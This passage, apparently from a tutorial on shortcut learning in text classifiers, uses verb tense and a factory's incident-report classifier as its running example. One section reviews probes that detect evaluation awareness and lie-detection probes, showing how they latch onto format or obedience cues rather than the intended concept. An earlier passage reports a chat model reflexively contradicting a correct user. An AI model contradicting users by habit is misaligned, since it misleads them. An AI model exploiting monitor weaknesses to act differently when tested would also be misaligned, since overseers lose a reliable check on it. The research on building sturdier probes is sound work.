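where *p* is the share of answers that agree with the grammatical feature. A score of 1 means that the model always relied on grammar, and −1 means that it always relied on the surface feature.

To measure the effect of pre-training, Warstadt and colleagues trained 12 versions of RoBERTa on between 1 million and 1 billion words and compared them with the published model, which was trained on about 30 billion. They also replaced 0.1%, 0.3% or 1% of the training sentences with ones that had only one of the two features and were labeled according to the grammatical one.

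| Words of pre-training | Usual choice without exceptions | Exceptions needed to tip most models towards grammar |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million | Surface | More than 1% |
| 10 or 100 million | Surface | Between 0.3% and 1% |
| 1 billion | Surface | Between 0.1% and 0.3% |
| About 30 billion | Mixed, with some preference for grammar | Sometimes none |

When the two cues were the irregular past and title case, 10 exceptions among 10,000 training sentences were enough to teach the published model which cue to use. The versions trained on 100 million or 1 billion words needed 100 exceptions.

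Most of the models with little pre-training could learn the grammatical features when no other cue predicted the labels. They needed far more pre-training text before they relied on grammar when an easier cue predicted the labels equally well. Models seldom relied on sentence length, but it was hard to get them to rely on grammar instead of title case.

Later results suggest that more pre-training is not always enough. *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge* (2025), which reports on a competition to train language models on small amounts of text, includes MSGS scores for two larger models. On the task that pairs a main verb in *-ing* with the word "the", the published RoBERTa scored −0.95 and Llama 2 scored −0.77, so both relied heavily on "the". Warstadt and colleagues had found that RoBERTa usually preferred grammar to this cue. The competition used only part of MSGS, so its scores are not directly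 comparable with theirs, but it is risky to assume that a large model will ignore an easy cue. Llama 2 did rely on grammar in another task, scoring 0.93 when "the" competed with the "eager to sleep" structure.

### Tracing a prediction to its training examples

A tester can also look for the training examples that pushed a model towards its answer. Han and Tsvetkov (2021), in *Influence Tuning*, measure the influence of one example on another by comparing their gradients, which show how a small change in each model parameter would affect the error on that example:

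influence = (*g*₁ · *g*₂) / (|*g*₁| |*g*₂|)

A value near 1 means that training on the first example would also reduce the error on the second. To check for a shortcut, Han and Tsvetkov take the training examples with the same label as the test example and compare the influence of those that share its surface cue with the influence of those that have a different cue. If the model does not rely on the cue, the two groups should have about the same influence.

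They first tried this on 1,500 sentences that BERT had to classify as short or long. Each began with "Negative." or "Positive.", and this word matched the label 90% of the time. After ordinary training, the difference in influence was 0.093, compared with 0.019 when they left the word out. Their method, influence tuning, alternates ordinary training with steps that reduce this difference. It lowered the difference to 0.035 and raised accuracy from 76.0% to 80.5% on test sentences in which the first word was unrelated to the label.

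They also used an MSGS task in which the two cues were a grammatical feature and the order of "the" and "a". They call the feature "syntactic category", which in MSGS means that the sentence contains an adjective, but their examples show a main verb in *-ing* instead. The training set had 5,000 sentences, about 15 of them exceptions. Influence tuning raised test accuracy from 75.3% to 88.2%. A model that relied only on word order would have scored 66.7%, because the order of "the" and "a" matched the label in two thirds of the test sentences.

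Influence tuning works only for a cue that somebody already suspects, and the training examples need annotations for it. When the researchers limited the annotations to half of the MSGS training set, average accuracy was 93.6%, higher than with all of them, so the results must vary considerably between runs. (The 93.6% also leaves out any runs that failed to learn the training set.)

The factory could compare how strongly its past-tense and present-tense training reports influence the output for a new report. This comparison is possible only because the training data includes 50 present-tense reports.

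Other tools start from a strange output and search for a cue that nobody suspected. Murray, Qi and colleagues (2026) describe one such output in *Chunky Post-Training*. When asked whether 5 + 8 = 13, the chat model Claude Haiku 4.5 answered that this was incorrect and that the correct answer was 5 + 8 = 13. They suspect that some feature of the question triggered a habit of contradicting the user. They demonstrated their tracing tool on a different model, Tülu 3, whose developers have published all its training data. Many of Tülu 3's failures had simple causes, such as an unnoticed correlation in one of the datasets.

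### A strength for each feature

MSGS showed that the outcome depends on which two features compete. In August 2026, researchers tried to predict the outcome by giving each feature a single strength score. They used 37 features of short passages, including the language, the presence of computer code, the emotional tone and whether the passage contained a lie. In one contest, they trained the model to separate Spanish code from English prose, then tested it on Spanish prose and English code to see which feature it had learned. They could build 663 pairs of features and ran two contests for each, the second with the combinations swapped (in this example, English code against Spanish prose), for a total of 1,326. Most of the work used Qwen3-1.7B, a small language model.

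The result of a contest between features A and B is the average log-odds, over the two test cells, that the model gives to the label A indicates. The researchers chose the strengths *s* so that

result ≈ *s*(A) − *s*(B)

If incident content had a strength of 5 and tense had a strength of 2, the predicted result would be the difference, 3, which corresponds to a probability of about 95% for the label that the content indicates. Chess ratings similarly predict a game's result from the difference between the players' ratings.

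To test the strengths, the researchers left out one pair at a time and predicted its winner from the rest. They were right for 92.4% of pairs with fine-tuned models and 96.5% with linear probes on the model's activations. Language was among the strongest features, and lying and harmful advice were among the weakest.

A single number does not fully explain which cue a model learns, because the (way the) cues are paired also matters. A model trained to separate confident, happy passages from hesitant, sad ones learned mood, but when confident was paired with sad and hesitant with happy, the model learned confidence. When two features were about equally strong, roughly 40% of the fine-tuning runs produced a model that gave the same answer to almost every passage.

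Tense is not one of the 37 features. The closest is whether a passage contains dates, years or clock times, and the list also includes commands and storytelling. The study therefore reports no strength for tense, so the factory would have to run its own contest to measure it.

### Why probes and fine-tuned models differ

The rankings for probes and fine-tuned models had a correlation of only 0.63. For a probe, a feature's strength depends mainly on how far it shifts the model's average activations. Suppose that feature A shifts them by a vector *a* and feature B by a vector *b*. The training passages have both features or neither, so a simple probe points along *a* + *b*. A test passage with A but not B lies, on average, (*a* − *b*)/2 away from the midpoint between the two classes, so its score is

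(*a* + *b*) · (*a* − *b*) / 2 = (|*a*|² − |*b*|²) / 2

If A causes the larger shift, the score is positive and the probe gives the label that A indicates. This assumes that the two shifts are additive, which is only approximately true.

Fine-tuning changes the model, so the model can learn to respond to a single word that hardly affects the average activations. Cues such as one planted word were much stronger in fine-tuned models than their effect on the average activations would suggest, and the researchers could not determine exactly why. Tense often depends on one word, so it may also be weak for a probe that averages over a whole message but stronger for a fine-tuned classifier, though this has not been tested.

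The researchers also tried naming the intended feature in the prompt, for example by telling the model to classify passages by how many specific figures they contained and to ignore everything else. This usually moved fine-tuned models towards the named feature, even if they had favoured the other one before. It barely affected the probes, because the activations for the passage hardly changed. If the factory fine-tuned a language model to answer a prompt, it could try adding "Decide whether the message reports an incident, whatever its tense". A probe would probably need better training data instead.

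Adding examples that separated the cues helped both probes and fine-tuned models, and the number of examples mattered more than their share of the data. In another experiment, the researchers added one of the two missing combinations to the training data, labelled by the weaker cue. In 69% of cue pairs, the model also classified the remaining combination by the weaker cue. This usually failed when one cue was much stronger than the other. For the factory, the same experiment would mean adding present-tense reports to the training data and testing on past-tense instructions.

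The researchers put the chance that their overall story is correct at around 80%, but think it more likely than not that at least one conclusion is wrong. AI tools carried out most of the experiments, and nobody reviewed the code in detail. The researchers worry most about the passages, which a language model wrote and they only spot-checked.

### Probes that detect the wrong concept

Some probes are meant to detect whether a model is being tested. Researchers train them on test questions and ordinary user requests, but test questions also tend to have a distinctive format, such as multiple choice. In *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, Devbunova (2026) separated a prompt's format from whether it was a test by having a language model rewrite user requests as benchmark questions. The tests in a casual format were the opening lines of dialogues from a dialogue-reasoning benchmark.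 The table shows how often two probes on Llama-3.1-8B classified a prompt as a test.

| Training data | Benchmark questions | Casual test prompts | User requests | User requests in benchmark format |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark questions and ordinary requests | 98.8% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 94.5% |
| All four combinations | 98.5% | 100.0% | 0.0% | 7.2% |

The first probe had learned the format. Its mistakes were not due to length, which the study had matched in the training data, or to formal language, since rewriting requests in an academic tone had almost no effect.

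The second row is weaker evidence that the new probe recognises tests. The probe's training and test prompts came from the same sources, so it may have learned to recognise the dialogues. It also classified none of the prompts from two collections of harmful requests as tests, although researchers use both collections to test models.

The wording of the training prompts can also affect conclusions about whole families of models. Noël (2026), in *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, varied only the text that presented the same tasks as a test or as ordinary use. The correlation between model size and the probe's score ranged from strongly negative to strongly positive, depending on the wording.

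Lie-detection probes have a similar problem. A model's true answers are usually also its most likely ones and follow its instructions, so a probe trained on them could learn any of these properties. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026) presents three tests in which truth conflicts with another property. In one, the model is told to put the answer to 7 + 6 in square brackets, but the true answer is written as "(13)" and the false one as "[11]", so only the false answer follows the instruction.

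The scores below, for Llama 3.3 70B, are the probability that a probe ranks a random true answer above a random false one. A score of 0.5 is chance, and 0 means the probe ranks every false answer above every true one.

| Property set against truth | Probes based on earlier work | New probe |
|---|---|---|
| How likely the model is to give the answer | 0.40–1.00 | 1.00 |
| Whether the answer matches an assigned character's belief | 0.00–1.00 | 1.00 |
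| Whether the answer follows a formatting instruction | 0.03–0.96 | 1.00 |

On the formatting test, all but one of the earlier probes scored below 0.4, so they tended to rate the obedient answer as true. The new probe's training data included questions that the model had been told to answer falsely, so the true answer was both disobedient and unlikely. An earlier probe with similar training data but no such questions scored 0.105 on the same test.

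Von Klinski and colleagues acknowledge that the perfect scores are not surprising, because they designed the training data to separate these properties. An earlier probe on another model, Gemma 4, scored almost perfectly on all three tests but still ranked most answers the wrong way round in a different experiment. The three tests probably do not cover every misleading cue.

### Collecting exceptions before interpreting importance scores

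The factory should therefore collect messages that separate tense from content before it interprets any importance score. It already has 50 present-tense reports and 50 past-tense instructions. It could split each group evenly between the training data and the test set, but testing on 25 messages of each kind would give only a rough estimate. If the classifier got 40% of the 25 wrong, the margin of error would be about 19 percentage points. With 100 messages, it would be about 10.

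The new messages should come from many people and situations. If one person wrote all the present-tense reports, or a language model generated them from a template, the classifier could learn to recognise their style.

Importance scores are also easier to interpret on these exceptions. In "The valve leaked", one word expresses both the past tense and the fault, and both indicate a report. In "The valve is leaking", the fault still indicates a report, but the present tense indicates the opposite. If a classifier relies on both tense and content, "is" should lower the score for "report" and "leaking" should raise it.

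## How does linguistic analysis check a finding about tense?

Suppose the factory's classifier gives different answers to "The valve was leaking" and "The valve is leaking", and misclassifies most of the present-tense reports in a new test set. The testers conclude that it relies on tense and that this is a mistake. Both conclusions depend on facts about English that the testers can't learn by measuring the model. A linguist would ask whether the testers measured tense, what time the verbs refer to, whether the correct label depends on that time, and how the model classifies sentences whose tense doesn't appear with its usual label.

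### Part-of-speech tags are not tenses

Researchers with thousands of sentences to check usually determine tense from part-of-speech tags. But each tag describes one word, and English often uses two or three words to express a tense. In "The pump was failing", only "was" marks the past, and "failing" has the tag VBG whatever the tense.

| Tag | Form | Uses that share the tag |
|---|---|---|
| VBD | Past | "The pump failed" (a past event), "If the pump failed, the alarm would sound" (an imagined one) |
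| VBZ, VBP | Present | "The pump fails", but also "has" in "The pump has failed" |
| VBG | *-ing* form | "was failing" (past), "is failing" (present), "Failing to close the valve is dangerous" (no tense) |
| VBN | Past participle | "has failed" (present perfect), "was closed" (past), "must be closed" (an obligation) |
| VB | Base form | "did not fail" (past), "will fail" (future), "to fail" (no tense), "Close the valve" (a command) |

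When Ravichander and colleagues probed NLI models for tense, they counted the *-ing* form as present, so a probe had to label "was failing" as present to be scored correct. Recognising the ending would help a probe do this, but recognising the actual tense would lead to errors. Their main conclusion still holds, because they wanted to show that models encode a property the task doesn't require, and a mixture of tense and word endings is also such a property. But their probe accuracies of about 80% don't measure how well the models represented past time.

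Fang, Wang and colleagues (2023) treated tags as tenses in *Getting Sick After Seeing a Doctor?*, a study of how models put events in order. In one example, a speaker named Albright "told" something to ambassadors who had come "to offer condolences". They describe "told" as past tense and "offer" as present tense. But "offer" is an infinitive here, so it has no tense and would look the same in "will come to offer condolences".

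Fang and colleagues repeated the mistake in their remedy. They asked ChatGPT for a passage in which the telling comes after the offering, to use as an example in a prompt. ChatGPT wrote about someone who offers a friend a ride "all the time" and whose friend then "told" them about other plans. Here "offer" really is in the present tense, and describes a habit rather than a single event. Fang and colleagues report that models could then answer the original question correctly. Because the passage's grammar differs from that of "came to offer", it may have helped simply by showing that "after" was a possible answer.

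Reading the tense from the first verb in the verb phrase avoids most of these errors. "Was failing" and "did not fail" then count as past, "has failed" as present perfect, and "to offer" as having no tense. *A Kind Introduction to Lexical and Grammatical Aspect* (Friedrich, Xue and Palmer, 2022) notes that programs often detect combinations of tense and aspect with high accuracy. Interpreting a combination is harder because the same one can have several meanings.

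### What time does a verb form refer to?

Linguists still describe tenses with a scheme that the philosopher Hans Reichenbach proposed in 1947. It has three points in time. Speech time (S) is when somebody speaks or writes the sentence, event time (E) is when the event happens, and reference time (R) is the time the sentence is about. In "By six o'clock the pump had failed", the reference time is six o'clock, and the event time is earlier.

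| Sentence | Order of the three times |
|---|---|
| The pump had failed | E < R < S |
| The pump failed | E = R < S |
| The pump has failed | E < R = S |
| The pump is failing | E = R = S |
| The pump will fail | S < R = E |
| The pump will have failed | S < E < R |

On a common modern reading of the scheme, tense expresses the relation between R and S, and the perfect ("has failed", "had failed") places E before R. "The pump failed" and "The pump has failed" can therefore describe the same event while differing in tense. The first is about a past time, while the second is about the present and suggests that the pump is still out of order. A factory that counted both as "past" would lose a distinction that matters for deciding which reports are urgent.

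The table gives the usual meanings, but in some English constructions the verb form does not match the time of the event.

| Sentence | Form | Time |
|---|---|---|
| "Pump fails in Building 3" (a headline or email subject) | Present | Past |
| "So last night I'm checking the gauge and the pump stops" (the historical present, common in stories) | Present | Past |
| "The train leaves tomorrow" | Present | Future |
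| "If it failed, the alarm would sound" | Past | Imagined, often future |
| "I wanted to ask you to close the valve" (a polite request) | Past | Present |

Friedrich and colleagues give another example, "I am going to Paris", in which the form used for an ongoing event can refer to a future one.

A test set can show whether a classifier follows a verb's tense or the time of the event only if it includes sentences in which the two differ. For example, "Pump fails in Building 3" uses the present tense for an event that is over, so a classifier that labels it as an instruction is probably responding to the tense.

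Headlines also avoid the main difficulty with editing tense, which is that the edit may change the correct label. As headlines, "Pump fails in Building 3" and "Pump failed in Building 3" refer to the same finished event. Even a factory that wants only finished incidents should give both the same label, so a large difference between their scores would be good evidence that the classifier relies on the verb's form.

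### Does an event's endpoint depend on its tense?

Even if the testers have identified tense correctly, they still need to know whether the task depends on it. Telicity, which is whether a description has a natural endpoint, is a useful case because tense correlates with it but doesn't determine it. For example, "replaced the seal" is telic and "ran smoothly" is atelic.

Linguists have two common tests for telicity. One is to add a length of time. "The technician replaced the seal in an hour" and "The pump ran smoothly for an hour" both sound natural, but swapping "in" and "for" makes the sentences odd or changes their meaning. The other test uses the *-ing* form. "Mary was pushing a cart" implies that she pushed a cart, so the description is atelic. "Mary was drawing a circle" does not imply that she drew one, because she may have stopped halfway. These examples come from *Aspectuality Across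 Genre* (Kober, Stone and colleagues, 2020).

Descriptions with the same verb and tense can differ in telicity, so the past tense does not make an event telic. Friedrich and colleagues point out that "He was swimming in the lake" is atelic, while "He was swimming across the lake" is telic.

Kober and colleagues nevertheless found signs that the two go together in English. They gave each verb form its own word vector, so the separate vectors for "look" and "looked" could carry information about tense. A simple classifier then predicted telicity from the verb alone or from the verb and a few words around it.

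| Texts | Always choosing the commonest label | Verb alone | Verb and nearby words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written texts of several kinds | 82.0% | 87.2% | 86.4% |
| Image captions | 61.8% | 78.8% | 79.1% |
| Phone conversations | 52.9% | 64.3% | 69.3% |

They attribute the good results from using the verb alone partly to a correlation between telic events and the past tense. Their examples include the telic "Fans turned on the players and manager" and the atelic "Four kayakers paddle through the water". But the vector for a verb form also identifies the verb. In the written texts, only 70 of about 570 verbs occurred with both labels, so a classifier could do well by learning each verb's usual label. Repeating the experiment with dictionary forms would show how much of the accuracy came from the inflection.

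Other research suggests that the correlation between tense and telicity is real. In *About Time*, Metheniti, Van de Cruys and Hathout (2022) cite studies of language learning in which children associate past-tense marking with telic verbs, and a study of adult usage that found a strong tendency to avoid the *-ing* form with telic verbs. These are habits of speakers rather than rules of grammar, but they make tense informative about telicity, in Eisenstein's terms. Telicity is still invariant to tense, since "draws a circle" has the same endpoint as "drew a circle", so a telicity classifier that relied on tense would be using a shortcut.

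### How people and models judge telicity

Zhao, Ngui and colleagues (2021), in *Do pretrained transformers infer telicity like humans?*, used the "in an hour" test in an experiment. They asked 59 native speakers of English to fill the gap in sentences like "John swam ___ 30 minutes" with "in" or "for", and compared the probabilities that BERT and RoBERTa gave the two words in the same gaps. Their examples are all in the past tense, so the study doesn't test for reliance on tense, but it shows which other clues people and models use.

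| Clue | Example | People | Models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verb | "swam" or "died" | Followed it | Followed it |
| Object | "built houses" or "built three houses" | Followed it | Followed numbers, but chose "for" too often after "a" and "the" |
| Result | "hammered the metal flat" | Preferred "in" | Had no preference or preferred "for" |
| Context | "and he is still baking it" | Followed it | Mostly followed it |

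In another version, Zhao and colleagues replaced the verbs and nouns with invented words. The models chose "for" more often as the unit of time grew from seconds to years, and people did too, but less strongly. When the sentence contained a result or a helpful context, people relied more on that clue than on the unit of time, while the models did the opposite. Length of time is a reasonable clue because events with an endpoint are often short, but "built a house" is telic even though building a house can take years.

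Even people did not always answer as linguists predict. "Died" is a standard example of a telic verb, yet 31 of the 59 participants preferred "John died for 10 minutes". Zhao and colleagues suggest that some may have imagined that doctors revived him.

### What "somewhat biased" by tense means

Metheniti and colleagues fine-tuned ten English language models, including several versions of BERT and RoBERTa, to label sentences as telic or atelic. They combined two existing datasets into one of 6,173 sentences and held back 10% for testing. For most models, they also tried marking the verb's position in the input. Test accuracy ranged from 80% to 88%. The best model, a large version of BERT, scored 88% with the verb marked and 81% without. A classifier that only counted words scored 61%.

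They then wrote their own sentences, including versions of the same sentence that differed in verb form or word order. The classifier made some revealing errors on these.

| Sentence | Correct label | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The cat drank all the milk | Telic | Every model chose "atelic" |
| The boy is eating an apple | Telic | Models chose "atelic" |
| I ate a fish for lunch at noon | Telic | Some models were wrong, but all were right with "had eaten" |
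| The Prime Minister made that declaration for months | Atelic | Most models were wrong, except when the sentence began with "for months" and used "has been making" |

Metheniti and colleagues conclude that the models are "somewhat biased" by tense and word order. Reichenbach's scheme allows a more precise conclusion. "Ate" and "had eaten" have the same tense, because both put the reference time in the past, but they differ in whether the event comes before that time. "Has been making" differs from "made" in tense, but it also adds the perfect and the *-ing* form. These examples are therefore better evidence that the models rely on aspect than that they rely on tense. The sentence about the cat also counts against a simple rule that the past tense means "telic".

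The training labels may have encouraged the models to use aspect. One of the two datasets came from Friedrich and Gateva, who labelled 1,863 sentences by hand and obtained further labels from English translations of Czech texts. Czech verbs mark whether the speaker presents an event as a whole (perfective) or not (imperfective). Friedrich and Gateva treated translations of perfective verbs as telic and those of imperfective verbs as atelic.

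Only about 335 of the hand-labelled sentences (18%) were atelic. Metheniti and colleagues list 2,661 atelic sentences from this source, so most of those labels must have come from Czech. An English translator will often write "was reading" for a Czech imperfective verb and "read" for a perfective one. The labels therefore probably match the form of the English verb more closely than telicity does, and a model that followed the verb form would reproduce them accurately.

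The handwritten test sentences have a similar problem. *Qu'est-ce que tu sais, BERT?* (Metheniti, 2023), a doctoral thesis that includes these experiments, lists "Kim is writing a song" as atelic but "The boy is eating an apple" as telic. By the test with the *-ing* form, both are telic, because Kim may never finish the song and the boy may never finish the apple. In an earlier round of experiments, six of eight versions of BERT labelled the sentence about Kim telic, which the thesis counts as an error.

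Metheniti's thesis also compares the attention weights in one version of BERT for "I read the book in an hour" and "I read the book for an hour". In the third layer, the verb gave slightly more weight to "for" than to "in", mostly in one of the layer's 12 attention heads. Otherwise it gave most weight to neighbouring words and to its subject and object. The verb is the same in both sentences, so the comparison doesn't test the effect of tense, and a single pair of sentences is little evidence about how the model judges telicity.

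A further experiment let the models attend only to the verb. Accuracy fell to between 49% and 53%, which suggests that the models rely on the context. However, Metheniti applied the restriction only during testing, so the models had not been trained on such input. The restriction also probably hid auxiliaries, because the marked verb positions leave them out. In "was eating", the model would then have had access to "eating" but not "was", the only word that marks the tense.

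### When the sources of the data differ in tense

Metheniti and colleagues also trained models to distinguish states, such as "Bread consists of flour", from actions, such as "She plays tennis". The models were 93–96% accurate, but the two datasets had very different proportions of states and actions. Of the sentences from Friedrich and Gateva, 1,860 described states and 38 actions. Of the image captions, 419 described states and 1,843 actions. A classifier that only recognised which dataset a sentence came from would have been right about 89% of the time on these sentences.

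Captions usually describe a picture in the present tense, while other texts use a wider range of tenses, so tense could have helped the models identify a sentence's source. Metheniti and colleagues asked whether their models had learned to recognise the datasets and concluded from the handwritten sentences that they had not. The models classified actions well but mistook several states for actions, including the sentence about bread. A model that associated short, simple sentences with captions would make the same mistakes, so these results don't rule out a shortcut.

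Telic sentences made up about 40% of each dataset, so knowing which dataset a sentence came from would have been little help in predicting whether it was telic. Checking the proportion of each label in each source takes a few minutes, and the factory could do this for its forms, emails and chat messages before training a classifier.

### Does tense show the order of events?

Tense is real evidence for some tasks, such as working out the order of events. In "The alarm sounded. The operator had closed the valve", the words "had closed" mean that the valve was closed before the alarm. If the verb were "closed", most readers would assume the opposite order. A model that ignored this difference would make an error.

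However, tense often does not determine the order of events. *Fine-Grained Temporal Relation Extraction* (Vashishtha, Van Durme and White, 2019) describes a boy who breaks a window and runs away as the neighbour comes out to confront him. The boy's parents cannot come for two hours because they are at work. The story is in the past tense, yet readers know that the parents were at work throughout and that the other events happened one after another. They infer this from the *-ing* form, words such as "when" and "because", and general knowledge.

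Vashishtha and colleagues asked people to mark the beginning and end of such events on a timeline, and trained a neural network to predict the answers. The network weights the words in each event description. The researchers suggest that if tense turned out to be useful, the network might give weight to "been" in "been sick". That weight would be ambiguous, because "been" has no tense of its own and could be part of "has been", which is about the present, or "had been", which is about the past.

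*WISTERIA* (Do, Halftermeyer and Dao, 2026) presents a model that selects the words with the highest attention weights for each pair of events. On MATRES, a dataset of news articles in which annotators ordered pairs of events, the model reached an F1 score of 0.843, where 1 is perfect, compared with 0.772 for an earlier model based on BERT. The researchers looked for tense, aspect and conjunctions among the selected words and report that the selection agrees with linguistic clues to time. They caution that attention weights do not fully explain the model's decisions.

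The model did best on MATRES when it selected 18 words at a time. A selection that large will usually include several verbs, whatever the model relies on. The selection supports a claim about tense only if words that mark tense are more common in it than in the surrounding text. In Do and colleagues' own example, a man "spent" seventy million dollars on a house and then "sold" it. Both verbs are in the past tense, so tense doesn't show their order. Readers know the order because people have to buy a house before they can sell it.

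### What happens when tense points to the wrong order?

Fang and colleagues measured how strongly each pair of tags predicts the order of two events. Their tense-bias score is the share of pairs with tags *t₁* and *t₂* that have the relation *r*:

*b*(*t₁*, *t₂*, *r*) = *c*(*t₁*, *t₂*, *r*) / Σ *c*(*t₁*, *t₂*, *r′*)

Here *c* counts examples in the training data, and the sum is over all possible relations. In MATRES, when the first event was tagged VBD and the second VB, the first came before the second in 70% of cases, after it in 27%, and at the same time in 3%. This score is for tags, and some of the correlation must come from infinitives, as the example of "told" and "offer" shows.

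They called a test example misleading if its correct relation scored below a threshold, which was 0.3 for "before" and "after". In their example, "told" comes after "offer", so the correct relation scores 0.27 and the example counts as misleading. They found 210 misleading examples in a sample of 1,000. The table gives the share of correct answers, as micro-F1.

| Model | Tense misleading | Other examples | Difference |
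|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa, fine-tuned on MATRES | 54.8% | 72.8% | 18.0 points |
| GPT-3.5, without training on MATRES | 36.7% | 60.3% | 23.6 points |

Fang and colleagues take the lower scores as evidence that such conflicts confuse the models, but the GPT-3.5 result suggests another explanation. GPT-3.5 answered "before" for 97% of the examples, so it was very unlikely to be following tense. Its score fell because "before" was the correct answer less often among the misleading examples. RoBERTa's score may have fallen partly for the same reason, since "before" was also the most common label in the data overall.

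A fairer test would compare pairs with the same correct label. Among pairs whose correct label is "after", some have tags that usually go with "after" and others have tags that usually go with "before". If RoBERTa did much worse on the second group, its preference for a common label could not explain the difference.

Training on generated counterexamples raised RoBERTa's score on the misleading examples from 54.8% to 57.2%, and its overall score from 70.8% to 72.2%. A general method for removing easy examples from the training data raised the score on the misleading examples further, to 62.5%, but lowered the overall score to 64.3%. That method did not target tense, so the result does not show what correcting for tense alone would do.

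### Conclusions that depend on tense and aspect

Tense and aspect also affect what a reader can conclude from a sentence. Kober and colleagues give the example "John has arrived in Vienna", which implies that he is there. "John will arrive in Vienna" does not support this conclusion, and neither does "John was arriving in Vienna", even though it is in the past tense.

Such differences can affect safety in the factory. "The technician has isolated the pump" means the isolation is complete and suggests it is still in place. "The technician was isolating the pump" leaves open whether the technician finished. Someone who treated the two sentences as equivalent might open a pump that was still connected.

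An NLI model could get many such cases right by predicting entailment whenever two past-tense sentences share a verb. It would correctly predict that "The valve was leaking" entails "The valve leaked", but it would wrongly predict that "The technician was replacing the seal" entails "The technician replaced the seal". In both pairs, the verb changes from the past *-ing* form to the simple past, so tense cannot explain why the correct answers differ. They differ because replacing a seal has a natural endpoint (it is telic) and leaking does not (it is atelic). A test that used only atelic verbs would not reveal the error.

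The phrase that gives a length of time can by itself determine whether an event was completed. In another of Kober and colleagues' examples, "wrote a sonnet in fifteen minutes" implies that the sonnet was finished, but "wrote a sonnet for fifteen minutes" doesn't. They also note that earlier work found this kind of reasoning about time difficult for models that represent words by their typical contexts.

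### A test set for the factory

The factory can now choose sentences that distinguish the rule it wants from the shortcuts a model might have learned. Suppose again that every message about an actual fault counts as a report, whether or not the fault is over. A model trained on the 1,000 messages might instead respond to one of these:

- the ending *-ed* anywhere in the message
- a main verb in the past tense
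- an event in the past, whatever the verb form
- a word for a fault, such as "fail" or "break"

The table shows the correct label for nine messages and the label that each shortcut would predict.

| Message | Correct label | *-ed* ending | Past main verb | Past event | Fault word |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The pump in Building 3 failed | Report | Report | Report | Report | Report |
| The pump in Building 3 broke | Report | Instruction | Report | Report | Report |
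| Pump fails in Building 3 | Report | Instruction | Instruction | Report | Report |
| The pump in Building 3 is failing | Report | Instruction | Instruction | Instruction | Report |
| Water is coming out of the pump | Report | Instruction | Instruction | Instruction | Instruction |
| The inspector asked everyone to keep the hatch shut | Instruction | Report | Report | Report | Instruction |
| I wanted to ask you to close the valve | Instruction | Report | Report | Instruction | Instruction |
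| Wear the approved gloves | Instruction | Report | Instruction | Instruction | Instruction |
| Call the control room if a pump fails | Instruction | Instruction | Instruction | Instruction | Report |

Every message in the first five rows reports a fault, but each has one fewer clue than the message above it. If the classifier's score drops sharply between "broke" and "Pump fails", the past-tense form is probably responsible. If it drops between "Pump fails" and "is failing", the classifier seems to respond to the time of the event.

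The model's errors are more informative than its accuracy, because each shortcut produces a different set of errors. A model that relied only on fault words would get seven of the nine messages right, while one that relied only on the tense of the main verb would get four right.

A real classifier may combine several clues. The tester can estimate their separate effects by fitting a weighted sum to the classifier's scores (the difference between the logits for "report" and "instruction"):

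score = *a* + *b*₁(*-ed*) + *b*₂(past form) + *b*₃(past event) + *b*₄(fault word) + *b*₅(actual fault)

Each clue equals 1 if it is present and 0 if it is absent. The nine kinds of message are just enough to separate the five effects, provided the effects add together. If *b*₂ is large, the classifier relies on the form of the verb even after the calculation accounts for the time of the event and the presence of a fault.

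The factory should write dozens of messages for each row, with different verbs and in different styles. With only one message per row, the classifier might be reacting to style, since "Pump fails in Building 3" also lacks the word "the" and the polite request begins with "I".

If the factory only wanted finished incidents, "The pump in Building 3 is failing" and "Water is coming out of the pump" would no longer be correctly labeled as reports. The time of the event would become part of the rule, but the form of the verb would still be a shortcut. The most useful messages would be "Pump fails in Building 3" and "I wanted to ask you to close the valve", because the form of the verb doesn't match the time it refers to.

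### Disagreement between linguists, annotators and languages

Any such table depends on linguistic judgements, some of which linguists dispute. For example, some treat the present perfect as a tense and others as a kind of aspect. Friedrich and colleagues trace some of the confusion to traditional grammars, which often call every combination of tense and aspect a "tense". A tester can avoid much of the argument by naming the exact forms, as in "The score falls by 30 points when 'was leaking' becomes 'is leaking'".

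Annotators differ too. For their phone conversations, Kober and colleagues had two people label the same 200 sentences as states, telic events or atelic events. Their agreement was 0.81 on Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance:

κ = (*pₒ* − *pₑ*) / (1 − *pₑ*)

Here *pₒ* is the observed agreement and *pₑ* is the agreement expected by chance. Given how common each label was in this dataset, a score of 0.81 means that the two annotators, linguistics students with written guidelines, gave the same label to about 88% of the sentences. Vashishtha and colleagues recruited members of the public online. The recruits' timelines for the same events had an average rank correlation of 0.665. When they judged how long an event lasted, on an 11-step scale from "instantaneous" to "forever", they differed by 2.24 steps on average.

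If people disagree about how to classify a sentence, a model's answer to it is poor evidence of a shortcut. The factory should leave out any test message its staff disagree on, but record the disagreements, because they may show that the definition of a report needs more work.

A test set for English may not work in another language. Metheniti and colleagues repeated their telicity experiment in French by machine-translating the English sentences and keeping the labels. Accuracy ranged from 69% to 77%. But when they checked 200 of the translated sentences by hand, only 73.5% of the labels were still correct, so the lower scores may be due more to wrong labels than to French itself.

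French also divides up time differently. *Il parle* can mean both "he speaks" and "he is speaking", so a French classifier can't rely on a separate present form for ongoing events. For past events, French marks a distinction that the English simple past doesn't. One of the French test pairs contrasts *ont chassé* with *chassaient*. Both can translate "chased", but the first is labeled telic and the second atelic, so a model could get this pair right from the verb form alone. French-speaking staff at the factory would therefore need test messages written for French, with a separate list of forms that can mislead.
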